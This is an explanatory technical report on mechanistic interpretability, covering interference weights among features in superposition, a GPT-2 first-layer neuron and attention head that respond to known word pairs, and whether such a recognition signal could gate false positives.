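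Tokens merged over one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating vectors inside attention, as Llama does, and over five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. In Llama 2-7B, going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. Merging is therefore often gradual, and a detector that looks unreliable in one layer may still contribute to a reliable result several layers later.

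## Harmful connections that a one-layer language model never removed

Overlapping features create accidental connections, because a virtual weight depends on how much the direction one component writes to overlaps with the direction another reads from. Two unrelated components are therefore connected unless those directions happen to be perpendicular. Researchers at Anthropic call these connections interference weights. A word-pair detector receives its evidence through virtual weights, so an interference weight can push it towards firing on the wrong pair.

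### Telling intended connections from accidental ones

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reuses the toy network of Elhage and colleagues but treats it as a circuit that should ideally connect each feature to itself with strength 1 and to every other feature with strength 0. The network's actual connection strengths are the entries of WᵀW. The note is informal, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to place low confidence in its claims.

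One of their networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions. It has 10,000 connections, of which only 100 are intended. W has 2,000 entries, so the network cannot set each connection separately. If every feature vector has length 1, the lower bound on squared overlaps given earlier implies that the 9,900 accidental connections have a typical size of at least 0.2.

In a language model, nobody knows the intended connections in advance, so the researchers compared two definitions of interference. The first defines it as any difference between a connection's actual strength and the strength it would have if the network could set every connection freely. The second sets a single connection to zero and measures the loss, counting the connection as real if the loss rises and as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

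The definitions differ on connections that a network leaves out. Suppose a connection would ideally have a strength of 0.8, but the network leaves it at 0 because representing it would disturb too many others. The first definition counts this as interference of −0.8, while the second counts no interference because there is nothing to remove. A search that uses the second definition would therefore miss any word pair that a model leaves out for this reason.

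The second definition also tests connections one at a time, but their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two groups of 100 features. Each input activated two features from one group and none from the other. On average, the features in a group raised one another's readings and lowered those of the other group. Removing this shared pattern raised the loss, even though the pattern helped only by offsetting interference from individual connections. So training can produce a broad signal that suppresses false readings across a whole group of features. *Localising recognition* conjectures something similar for GPT-2, but the signal in Olah and colleagues' network separates two groups of stored features, not known pairs from unknown ones.

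When the researchers retrained the 100-feature network from a different random start, the intended connections stayed the same while the accidental ones changed. A connection's size was also a fair guide to whether it was intended. For a harder case, they trained a network to compute a random set of connections among 128 features compressed into 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of its 16,384 connections were intended, and some accidental ones were just as large, so no size cut-off could separate the two kinds.

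In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment but kept the matrix that compresses the features fixed during training. They then learned a ranking of the connections by testing many of them together. Removing the lowest-ranked connections reduced the loss below that of the trained network. The accidental connections were harmful, but training could not remove them because no parameter controls a single connection. The fixed matrix probably exaggerates the harm, since the network could not rearrange its features to avoid collisions.

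An alternative is to split a network's weights directly into separate mechanisms. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether this method separates intended connections from interference in a case where the interference is known. Olah and colleagues question the method's assumption that the network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. If two features share one dimension in opposite directions and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. Adding a weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, which is wrong for both.

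### A small transformer with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons. It does not rescale the residual stream, so the researchers could multiply the matrices along each path exactly.

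Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder. The transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. A correction term makes up for its errors, so the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original. The next table shows the expanded model's connections, with counts calculated from the model's dimensions. The source of a connection can be a token or a position in the text.

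| From | To | Connections (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Score of a possible next token | 21.0 |
| Current token or position | MLP feature | 21.0 |
| MLP feature | Score of a possible next token | 16.8 |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | Score of a possible next token | 83.9 |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | MLP feature | 83.9 |
| Two tokens or positions | Attention score | 104.9 |

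Each direct connection between tokens is the overlap between a vector for the current token and a vector for a possible next token. The model has 16.8 million of these connections but only 2.1 million parameters to set them, or eight connections per parameter. Any change to one token's vector alters all 4,096 of its connections.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a connection. Its effectiveness is how far it moves the model's output probabilities:

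effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists the amounts by which the connection w changes the score of each possible next token, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts, with each token weighted by its probability p. E is the average over text. The formula uses a variance because raising every score by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ with and without the connection. It is measured in nats, like the model's loss.

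Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the connection:

helpfulness(w) = E[loss without w − loss with w]

A harmful connection has negative helpfulness, because the loss falls without it. For a connection of strength w that leads directly from a source with activation s to the score of token j, the two formulas become

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·yⱼ]

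where yⱼ is 1 if j is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. For a positive connection, the first term of the helpfulness formula is the cost of taking probability away from other tokens. The second is the benefit when j turns out to be right.

The table below applies these formulas to a single occurrence of a source with activation 1 and a connection of strength 2.

| Probability of the linked token | Is it the next token? | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
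|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | no | 0.00002 | −0.00001 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.42 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.42 | +1.70 |

The same connection can have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how probable the linked token already is. It can also help on some occasions and harm on others. In the cases with a probability of 0.3, it helps on balance if the token is right more than 15% of the time.

### The link from "IN" to "utions"

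The training text contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to each candidate token's score: a direct path from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the MLP. The highest-scoring candidate is "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only candidate that scores fairly high on all three.

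If position is ignored, the token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to "utions", the end of words such as "solutions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the second term in the helpfulness formula is always zero and the first is always negative. The connection can therefore only do harm.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" has very little effect, because the other paths lower the score of "utions" and keep its probability close to zero. Turner and colleagues call this outvoting. The connection is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN". When they ranked the connections by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell in the ranking, and "T", "E" and other continuations in capitals ranked highest.

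Training does little to remove such a connection once the other paths have made "utions" improbable, because the gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong candidate's score equals that candidate's probability. Removing the connection would also mean changing the vector for "IN" or the one for "utions", each of which is used by thousands of other connections.

This connection predicts a successor from one token, whereas a detector recognizes a stored pair. Outvoting would have to work differently for a detector. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1, so a wrong candidate becomes unlikely when others score much higher, but detectors don't compete in this way. For a detector to stay off, the opposing evidence must reach the same neuron and keep its pre-activation below the threshold. If the detector fires anyway, a later component can still outweigh it, as the threshold on the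 total votes does for "Peyton Ruth".

The connections that feed a detector also run through the crowded residual stream, so some are bound to be accidental. Each "IN" in the training text pushed the model slightly to weaken the link to "utions", but a combination that never occurs provides no such push.

### A feature held back by the current token

One of the transcoder's features is more like a pair detector, because it depends on both the current token and earlier ones. It fires strongly on line breaks within blocks of code declarations and only weakly on some other whitespace. Earlier tokens that indicate code, such as "public", add to the feature's input through attention, by similar amounts on line breaks and other whitespace. But the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct connections to the feature, so it fires on them only when the input from attention is much larger.

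Here the detector exists and receives evidence for a match, but a negative signal keeps it inactive or only weakly active on the wrong input. This signal depends only on the current token, not on whether the model has learned the combination.

A simple measure that counts a connection's effect only when the target feature is active would miss such suppression. Turner and colleagues instead recalculated the feature's activation without the connection, which shows when the connection has kept the feature off.

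The transformer has no bias terms, so its neurons lack the simplest filter against interference, the negative bias seen in the toy networks. The transcoder's features do have biases and thresholds, which help them imitate the neurons. In the transformer, inputs that are present at every token can partly serve the same purpose as a bias. The feature for line breaks receives input from the position both directly and through attention. These two inputs change in opposite directions as the position changes, so their sum stays roughly constant, at no more than about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. A model with biases, such as GPT-2, may rely less on outvoting than this one.

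### How common harmful connections are

Not all large connections are like the link to "utions". In a feature for Chinese text, the largest connections lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and they are helpful. But in a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest connections lead to tokens in Arabic script, and they are ineffective and harmful.

Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million connections on about 537 million tokens of text. They then removed connections, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on separate text. The last column of the table compares the increase in loss with the 4.94 nats per token by which the full model beats uniform guessing.

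| Connections removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Share of the model's advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 0.003% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 1.4% |

Removing the smallest connections first did more damage at every level. With only 1% of the connections left, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance was poor even when those were the most effective ones.

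Measuring helpfulness takes far more computation, so the researchers did so only for a random sample of 7,765 connections, using a billion tokens. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of them and negative for about 40%, though many averages of either sign were too close to zero to be reliable. The remaining 12.7% were dead, meaning they had no effect.

Harmful connections are thus nearly as common as helpful ones, but much weaker. In the sample, the helpful effects total about 13 times the harmful ones. Scaled up to the whole model, the helpful connections would lower the loss by about 6 nats per token and the harmful ones would raise it by about half a nat. These totals are very rough, because the effects of removing many connections do not simply add up, and random error inflates both. Still, the net reduction is fairly close to the model's actual advantage of 4.94 nats, and half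 a nat would be a substantial increase in loss.

Another sample of 1,111 connections covered the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This is expected if training mainly corrects connections that noticeably affect the output.

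Longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections. Training made a single pass over about 98 million tokens, and the loss was still falling at the end. Some of the transcoder's features also mix several meanings, which makes their connections harder to judge. The link from "IN" to "utions" doesn't have this problem because it connects two tokens.

The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a simpler description. For example, the model may group tokens by language or part of speech, so that one rule replaces thousands of separate connections.

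### Combinations that natural data never produces

These measurements cover harm on ordinary text, where other connections have no effect. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, in which many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the features they link were never active together. Such a connection does not increase the training loss, but it could affect the model's output on an unusual input.

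Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, shows how this can happen. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute these errors to many small interferences adding up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker raises each by 0.1. Each feature adds only 0.005 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.5. A bias of −0.1 would block any one of these contributions alone but let most of the total through.

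They argue that ordinary training keeps the average interference low, but resisting an attacker requires limiting the worst-case interference. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, except where the features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks on altered inputs made them less vulnerable and also reduced their superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether greater robustness goes with less superposition, and only with an indirect measure. The results agreed with those from the toy networks.

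Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must identify the class with the most evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempts to make it answer wrongly failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their direction was close to the one predicted from the overlaps between classes (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). According to the researchers, attacks succeed by activating features "in combinations natural data never produces".

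The overlaps also depended on which features tended to occur together in the training data. Attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time when the data allowed many arrangements of the features, but 98% of the time when the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement. Language models trained on similar text might therefore share some of their false positives, though nobody tested this here.

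The same link between overlaps and attacks appeared in image classifiers, and it was strongest when the final layer had the fewest dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't conclude that it causes every vulnerability.

An unseen combination such as "social estate" is much milder than an attacker's input, because it swaps one ordinary token for another and nobody chose it to do as much damage as possible. But training has never penalised the model's response to either. Outvoting has the same weakness, because the paths that suppress "utions" learned to do so in the contexts where "IN" appears in the training text, and they may fail in others.

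## A GPT-2 neuron that responds to known word pairs

Votes among neurons, negative biases and opposing connections can all suppress false positives without any signal that a pair is known. In 2025, Alex Gibson, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, described a neuron in the smallest GPT-2 that seems to provide such a signal. He was trying to list the names and phrases a model has learned by reading its weights, using as little text as possible. He took a hint from earlier work, in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler features, and found features that activate on the last token of a familiar name.

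Gibson described the neuron in two versions of a forum post. The first, *Enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, is mainly about producing the list. The second explains the mechanism step by step and adds the conjecture mentioned earlier in this report about why a model would have such a neuron.

### Ten pairs and one neuron

For the later version, Gibson chose five known pairs: "George Bush", "hot dog", "Social Security", "real estate" and "Air Force". He also made up five unknown ones: "Shark car", "Hot cat", "Arctic vine", "Time swing" and "Bottle Loop". He used three pairs of each kind for the search and held out the other two. A neuron qualified if its activation was above 0 on every known pair and below 0.05 on every unknown pair. Of the 3,072 neurons in the first layer, only number 2946 qualified.

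A test on three known and three unknown pairs is small enough for some neurons to pass by chance. If every neuron fired at random on 15% of inputs, about six of the 3,072 would pass. Adding the held-out pairs, for ten in total, lowers the expected number to 0.1.

In the first version, neuron 2946 is one of several that respond to known names. Its activation is typically around 2 on known pairs and close to zero on unknown ones, though it misses some known names. Gibson recalls trying fewer than five examples before he checked the neuron on Neuronpedia, a website that shows which texts activate each neuron. Both accounts can be right, because a strict test rejects any neuron that misses a single known pair.

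The choice of words is a bigger problem than the number of pairs. The known and unknown pairs share no word except "hot", and the capital letter in "Hot cat" makes even that a different token. A neuron that fired on "Bush", "dog", "Security", "estate" and "Force", whatever word came before, would pass the test. Recombined pairs such as "real Security" and "Air estate" could have ruled this out. Three of the five known pairs also concern American public life, while none of the unknown ones do.

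Gibson knew the set was tiny. He argued that he could be careless at this stage because a better test would follow. If he had found the right circuit, he could use it to discover known pairs that were not in the set.

### How the neuron tells pairs apart

The first layer of GPT-2 has 12 attention heads. In an earlier post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, Gibson sorted them by where they attend, using their attention to particular tokens and their positional pattern. The positional pattern is the attention a head would produce if every token in the text were the same.

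| Heads | Where they attend | What a neuron can learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 7 | About the last five tokens | Which tokens came just before |
| 1 and 5 | Copies of the current token | The current token |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 | About the last 50 tokens | The topic or style of the text |
| 11 | Unclear | Unclear |

Heads 1 and 5 add little beyond the current token, so Gibson counts them as part of the direct path, through which the current token's vector reaches the neuron without attention. He sets aside the heads that depend mainly on distant tokens. Of the three local heads, Head 7 has the largest influence on neuron 2946. It raises the neuron's pre-activation on known pairs and lowers it on unknown ones.

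Head 7 can do this because it attends almost entirely to the previous token when the two tokens form a known pair, but spreads its attention over about five tokens when they don't.

This change can be sharp. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) approximates a first-layer head's attention to a token as a positional weight times a content weight, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. If six nearby tokens have equal weights, each gets a sixth of the attention. In the first version of the post, most known pairs had an attention score about 4 points above the average. If this is the score just before attention exponentiates it, a lead of 4 multiplies the matching token's weight by e⁴, or about 55. That token would then get 55/60 of the attention, or 92%.

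What the neuron receives from Head 7 is an average over the tokens it attends to. The recognition component of the pre-activation is therefore roughly

z ≈ D(b) + a₁c(x₁) + a₂c(x₂) + … + aₙc(xₙ)

Here b is the current token, and D(b) is the direct path's contribution, including the neuron's bias. The aᵢ are the shares of Head 7's attention, which add up to 1. Each c(xᵢ) is what token xᵢ would contribute if Head 7 attended to nothing else. It equals the token's vector multiplied by the head's output matrices and the neuron's input weights, corrected for the model's rescaling.

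The next table uses invented numbers for the texts "He wrote about social security" and "He wrote about real security". The second text ends in "real security", which is not a known pair, although "real" can begin one.

| Token | Contribution c if Head 7 attended only to it | Attention in "social security" | Attention in "real security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | −2 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| wrote | −1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
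| about | −2 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| social / real | +2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| security | −1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The attention-weighted sum of the contributions is 1.66 for "social security" and −0.65 for "real security". "Security" often ends a known pair, so we assume the direct path adds 0.5 in both texts. The pre-activation is then 2.16 for the known pair and −0.15 for the unknown one, and GELU maps these to activations of about 2.1 and −0.07.

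Each part of the sum rules out a different kind of mistake:

- The direct path checks that the current token can end a known pair. A word like "about" would get a negative D.
- Head 7's attention checks that the two tokens go together. If they don't, words such as "He" and "about" dilute the contribution of "real".
- The previous token's own contribution checks that it can begin a known pair. If Head 7 attended to "about" by mistake, the neuron would receive nearly −2 from it.

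The earlier proof about cross matches does not apply here, because the previous token's contribution now depends on the token that follows it. In the example, "real" contributes 0.5 before "security" but would contribute 1.8 before "estate". One neuron can therefore respond to "social security" and "real estate" and stay off for "real security" and "social estate", if Head 7 can distinguish all four pairs.

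Dilution works only if some of the preceding words cannot begin known pairs. Gibson points out that a text made up entirely of words that can begin them should falsely activate the neuron, since Head 7 would pick up positive contributions wherever it attended. If the four words before "security" all had a contribution of +2, spread-out attention would still give 1.4, and the pre-activation would be 1.9, almost the same as for a known pair. Gibson did not test such a text. This is unlikely to happen in ordinary text, which contains enough articles, prepositions and other words that cannot begin known pairs.

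### A separate look at Head 7

Kamoda and colleagues studied the same attention layer and also found that Head 7 was best suited to joining tokens. They started from word counts and did not examine any neurons. The input to the first layer is a token vector plus a position vector, so they could split each attention score exactly into six terms. Two depend only on the tokens: how well the current and earlier tokens match, and how much attention the earlier token attracts regardless of the current one. Two depend only on the positions, and the last two depend on both tokens and positions.

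The term that measures how well two tokens match matters most here. For each possible current token, the researchers ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens by this term. They compared the ranking with how often each pair occurs in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. They scored each head by its average AUROC, roughly the probability that a pair drawn from real text outranks one drawn at random. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

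| Head | Average AUROC | Gibson's description |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | local |
| 11 | 0.81 | unclear |
| 6 | 0.79 | broad |
| 0 | 0.73 | broad |
| 4 | 0.69 | local |
| 3 | 0.63 | local |
| 1 | 0.40 | copies of the current token |
| 5 | 0.29 | copies of the current token |

Head 7's best match for "Korea" is "North", and its best match for "Einstein" is "Albert". For "chloride", its top matches include "aluminum", "copper", "vinyl" and "sodium". Kamoda and colleagues confirmed on real text that the head attends more to nearby tokens. Both matching and nearness matter, as the table shows. Head 6 is better than Heads 3 and 4 at matching tokens that occur together, but its attention is spread too widely to show whether they were adjacent.

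An AUROC of 0.88 supports the matching step in Gibson's account. But the score is based on how common a pair is, and a common pair such as "of the" needn't be a unit. An AUROC this high can still allow many mistakes, because for each current token, even the top 0.1% of the ranking contains 50 earlier tokens.

Kamoda and colleagues found that another of the six terms tends to give common tokens lower scores in Head 7, whatever the current token is (the rank correlation with frequency is −0.68). Words such as "He" and "about" may therefore get less attention than the example assumes, which would weaken the dilution. If "real" got 45% of the attention, "wrote" 25%, "security" 20% and the other two words 5% each, Head 7 would contribute +0.25 instead of −0.65. The pre-activation would then be 0.75, and the neuron would fire on "real security". On Gibson's five unknown pairs, Head 7's contribution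 was clearly negative, but five pairs are too few to tell how often this holds.

Many words are a single token and need no merging, so something should switch the merging off for them. Kamoda and colleagues did not find out what does this. The direct path to neuron 2946 could be a small part of the answer, since it depends on whether the current token is likely to end a pair.

### Listing the pairs the model knows

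Gibson turned the circuit into a filter that works on the weights. In the first version, it has two steps:

1. Compute Head 7's matching score for every possible pair of tokens. For each second token, keep the first tokens that score about 4 points above the average, as long as they also score higher than the second token does with itself.
2. Assume that Head 7 attends only to the first token. Add that token's contribution to the direct path's contribution, and keep the pair if the total is above a chosen threshold.

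The first step cuts about 2.5 billion pairs to about a million, or roughly 20 first tokens for each second token. The later version replaces the 4-point rule with a minimum share of Head 7's attention, calculated as if the pair followed a fixed, generic piece of text. The whole filter runs in under a second on a modest graphics processor. It still computes a score for every pair, so it saves time only because each score takes much less computation than a run of the model.

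The first version's list contains "Wall Street", "Harry Potter", "fossil fuels" and "Pacific Ocean", none of which Gibson supplied as examples in the later search. It also contains "Capitol dioxide" and "Mechanical Manning". The later version's list mixes "Tom Brady", "Final Fantasy" and "steering wheel" with "Mexican Republic", "electrical flowers" and "Heavy Dad".

In the first version, Gibson writes that it "feels like at least 50%" of the pairs are real, but this is an impression, and the later version gives no figure. He chose thresholds that kept the lists short enough to print, so they show the highest-scoring pairs, though he says the quality doesn't fall much at lower thresholds.

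Even so, half would be a high share. If GPT-2 knew 25,000 pairs, the illustrative number from earlier sections, they would make up one in 100,000 of all possible pairs and at most one in 40 of the million that pass the attention step. The neuron and the direct path would have to supply a lot of information to raise that share to half. This fits Gibson's remark that the attention step alone leaves too much nonsense to find anything interesting.

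The lists support only part of the mechanism, though. The filter assumes that Head 7 attends entirely to the first token, so the lists cannot show whether spread-out attention keeps the neuron off. Gibson also did not measure how many known pairs the filter misses. One reader suggested comparing its output with pairs generated by choosing random first tokens, letting the model predict the second, and keeping the confident predictions. Gibson replied that a trained probe could also find known pairs, though more slowly, but he did not compare the results.

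### Why "electrical flowers" gets through

Head 7's full table of matching scores has 2.5 billion entries, but the head works in only 64 dimensions, so the table's rank is at most 64 and the head cannot set each entry separately. The earlier estimate that a head can handle about 2,000 unrelated pairs with modest errors gives a rough sense of this limit.

Accidental matches are hard to avoid in only 64 dimensions. Out of 50,257 random directions, about 24 will overlap with any given direction by more than 0.4. In 768 dimensions, practically none would. Gibson argues that with a large enough residual stream, the head could match each ending with its true beginnings and attend evenly to everything else, but that the head's low rank allows only an approximation.

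Related words probably make the problem worse, because their vectors tend to lie close together. For example, the later list contains "Orlando Lightning", but the Lightning are a hockey team from Tampa, another city in Florida.

An accidental match must still activate the neuron, and some first tokens do this very easily. "Serge" appears nine times in the first version's list, in pairs such as "Serge Johnson", "Serge Bryant" and "Serge balls". Gibson noticed the same problem with famous surnames, each of which tends to appear with about five wrong first names. He explains that first names make large positive contributions to the neuron because they occur in many known pairs. If Head 7 confuses two first names, the neuron cannot otherwise distinguish which one belongs with the surname.

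Some of the lists' entries are cross matches in the strict sense. The first version's list contains "Orange Guard" as well as "Orange County" and "Coast Guard". People rarely write pairs like "Orange Guard", so the tests on the Pythia models left them out, and Gibson does not expect training to have removed them.

Other entries look like mistakes but may come from longer names. "Call Duty", "Ghost Shell" and "Major Baseball" each lack a word or two from "Call of Duty", "Ghost in the Shell" and "Major League Baseball". Head 7 covers about five tokens, so at "Duty" it can usefully attend to "Call" with "of" in between. The filter ignores distance and lists the two words as adjacent. "Robert Down" and "Chris Hem" are probably the beginnings of "Robert Downey" and "Chris Hemsworth", which the tokenizer splits. A count of real pairs would depend on how one treats these cases and oddities such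 as "Vermont Republic", which was an actual state in the eighteenth century.

### What the evidence leaves open

Gibson did not switch off neuron 2946 or Head 7 to measure the effect on the rest of the model, so his evidence shows where the neuron's signal comes from but not whether any later component uses it. He also traced the circuit for this neuron only, although the first version mentions several similar neurons and suggests that the MLP combines them to classify pairs more reliably.

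The signal isn't pure either. According to the first version, Neuronpedia's examples suggest that neuron 2946 responds somewhat more to American topics, though it responds to many other names too. Gibson considers this irrelevant to his list because the filter includes only the pair circuit's contributions. But a later component in the model receives the neuron's whole activation, without that filter.

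The preference could come from the heads that Gibson set aside. In his work on context-sensitive neurons, he found that six of the first layer's heads together produce something like a running summary of the surrounding text, which many neurons take as input. Neuron 704, for example, responds to Commonwealth English: words such as "colour" and "Labour" push it up, while "Texas" and "GOP" push it down. If neuron 2946 received an extra 0.5 in a text about American politics, the pre-activation for "real security" in the example would rise from −0.15 to 0.35, and the neuron would fire on an unknown pair because of the topic.

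GPT-2 may also sort out pairs such as "Serge Johnson" after the first layer, a possibility that Gibson raises himself. Busigin and Pinter tested two larger versions of GPT-2 on split words, copying the residual stream at the last piece from a run where the merge succeeded into one where it failed. Copying it after the second layer closed only 2.3% of the gap between the two runs, compared with about 60% in Llama 2-7B. In GPT-2, closing 80% of the gap took until the eighth layer.

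The Llama experiments also raise doubt about how far the mechanism extends to other models. In Gibson's circuit, the change in Head 7's attention separates known pairs from unknown ones. In Llama, copying attention patterns from one run to another made almost no difference, and nearly all of the effect came from the content that attention carried over from the first word piece. But the Llama inputs consisted of only a start marker and two word pieces, so attention had few positions to spread across and surrounding words could hardly dilute it.

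### The recognition proposal

The first version of the post does not discuss what the neuron is for. In two sentences at the end of the later version, Gibson proposes that the model can use it to manage interference between bigrams in superposition, but he does not test this with an experiment. As long as the neuron fires only on known bigrams, he writes, the model can "ignore interference from unknown bigrams". Suppose that "real security" partly activates the stored detectors for "real estate" and "social security". If neuron 2946 stays off, later layers could in principle treat those activations as noise.

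## Would a recognition signal protect the stored pairs?

Gibson's proposal leaves most of its assumptions unstated. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. GPT-2 stores so many pairs that their detectors overlap.
2. Unknown pairs set off some of these detectors, and the false positives do harm.
3. The recognition signal separates known pairs from unknown ones more reliably than the detectors do without it.
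4. The signal reaches the detectors, or the components that read them, and can suppress them.
5. Training rewards the model for using the signal in this way.

The first four would make a gate possible and useful. The fifth gives a reason to expect that GPT-2 actually has one.

### How much interference there is to suppress

The first premise is likely but still an inference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not prove it. Shi and colleagues note that random starting weights or regularisation can produce such neurons even when every feature could have its own dimension.

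There is also some early evidence against heavy crowding in GPT-2. In *Rotations in superposition*, a post about hand-built networks, one of the authors, Lucius, describes splitting the weights of models like the smallest GPT-2 into independent pieces. He rarely found more pieces than a layer has neurons. The post suggests that facts with the same answer can share a lookup. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model can work without separating them. If many word pairs share detectors this way, a gate has less interference to suppress.

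The second premise depends on what happens after a false positive. *Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates how errors spread when many small networks, called circuits, share the neurons of a larger one. Only a few circuits should be active on any input, but their signals leak into the inactive ones. If the inactive circuits respond, they send noise back to the active ones in the next layer. With T circuits of d neurons each in a network with D neurons per layer, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) at every layer. This factor is above 1 whenever the circuits together need more neurons than the layer has. The construction avoids this growth by requiring inactive circuits to output zero when they receive a small stray signal.

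In a network with only one computing layer, the noise cannot enter a later layer's computation, so training puts less pressure on the network to suppress it. Most of the toy networks described so far have only one such layer, so a gate is less likely to form in them.

False positives can also be useful because overlaps between related features can supply evidence, as the "Beatles" example from Prieto and colleagues shows. A gate that suppressed every detector on unknown pairs would also weaken the response to a misspelled name.

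### What a gate could gain

The possible gain is easy to calculate, but only with assumed numbers, because no experiment has measured them. In the earlier example with 20 active features, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 pushed about 970 of a million detectors above a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose recognition lowers every detector's reading by 0.3 when the pair is unknown. Noise must then exceed 0.8 to cause a false positive, and the expected number of false positives falls to about 0.4. Raising every threshold to 0.8 would have the same effect on unknown pairs, but a known pair with a signal of 1 would then go undetected about 11% of the time, compared with 0.1% at the old threshold. The gate avoids this loss because it lowers readings only when the pair is unknown.

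GPT-2 probably has far fewer than a million pair detectors. With 25,000, the number of false positives would fall from 24 to about 0.01.

However, the gate doesn't reduce false positives on known pairs. On "real estate", recognition leaves every threshold at 0.5, so about 970 of the million detectors still fire alongside the correct one. If a fifth of all tokens ended a known pair, the gate would reduce the average number of false positives per token from 970 to about 194. Suppressing the rest would require a signal that identifies which pair is present.

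Cross matches are harder to stop than random noise. A detector for "real estate" may read 1 on "real security", just as it does on the stored pair. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.7, which is still above the threshold. The next table shows what happens with stronger gates.

| Amount subtracted when recognition is off | False positives from noise, per million detectors | Full-strength cross matches that still fire | Known pairs missed when recognition fails |
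|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 970 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.5 | practically none | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | practically none | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last two columns add up to 100% because the reading is 1 in both cases and the gate subtracts the same amount from each. A gate strong enough to stop cross matches will therefore also silence the detector for any known pair that recognition misses.

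Errors in the recognition signal therefore matter. If the signal misses one known pair in ten, a gate that subtracts 0.3 raises the overall share of missed pairs from 0.1% to about 1.2%, while a gate that subtracts 1 raises it to about 10%. If the signal wrongly comes on for 5% of unknown pairs, those pairs lose the gate's protection and each cause about 970 false positives, which raises the average over all unknown pairs from 0.4 to about 49.

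These averages assume that recognition errors and detector errors are independent, which is probably false. "Orange Guard", for example, is a likely false positive for the detectors of "Orange County" and "Coast Guard", and it also passes Gibson's recognition filter. Recognition does use extra information, since Head 7 compares the two words. The third premise is therefore plausible for ordinary unknown pairs but doubtful for cross matches like "Orange Guard", where a gate is most needed.

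### Ways to build a gate

Neuron 2946 cannot suppress other neurons in its layer, because they all read the residual stream before any of them adds its output. A gate therefore has to act through an earlier component or on a later layer.

The first possibility is that Head 7 itself is the gate. Its output enters the residual stream before the first MLP, so every neuron in that layer receives it. Many of these neurons already share the summary of the surrounding text that Gibson found, so they could also share a signal from Head 7. On unknown pairs, Head 7 picks up filler words, which could lower the input to all the pair detectors at once.

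Spread-out attention also weakens the evidence from the previous word. In the earlier invented example, "social" gets 90% of Head 7's attention before "security", but "real" gets only 25%. If 90% counts as a full contribution of 1, 25% counts as about 0.28. A detector shared by "social security" and "real estate", with a bias of −1, then receives 0.28 + 1 − 1 = 0.28 on "real security" instead of 1, which is below the threshold of 0.5 even without suppression. In this case, neuron 2946 would only duplicate a difference that the other neurons already receive directly.

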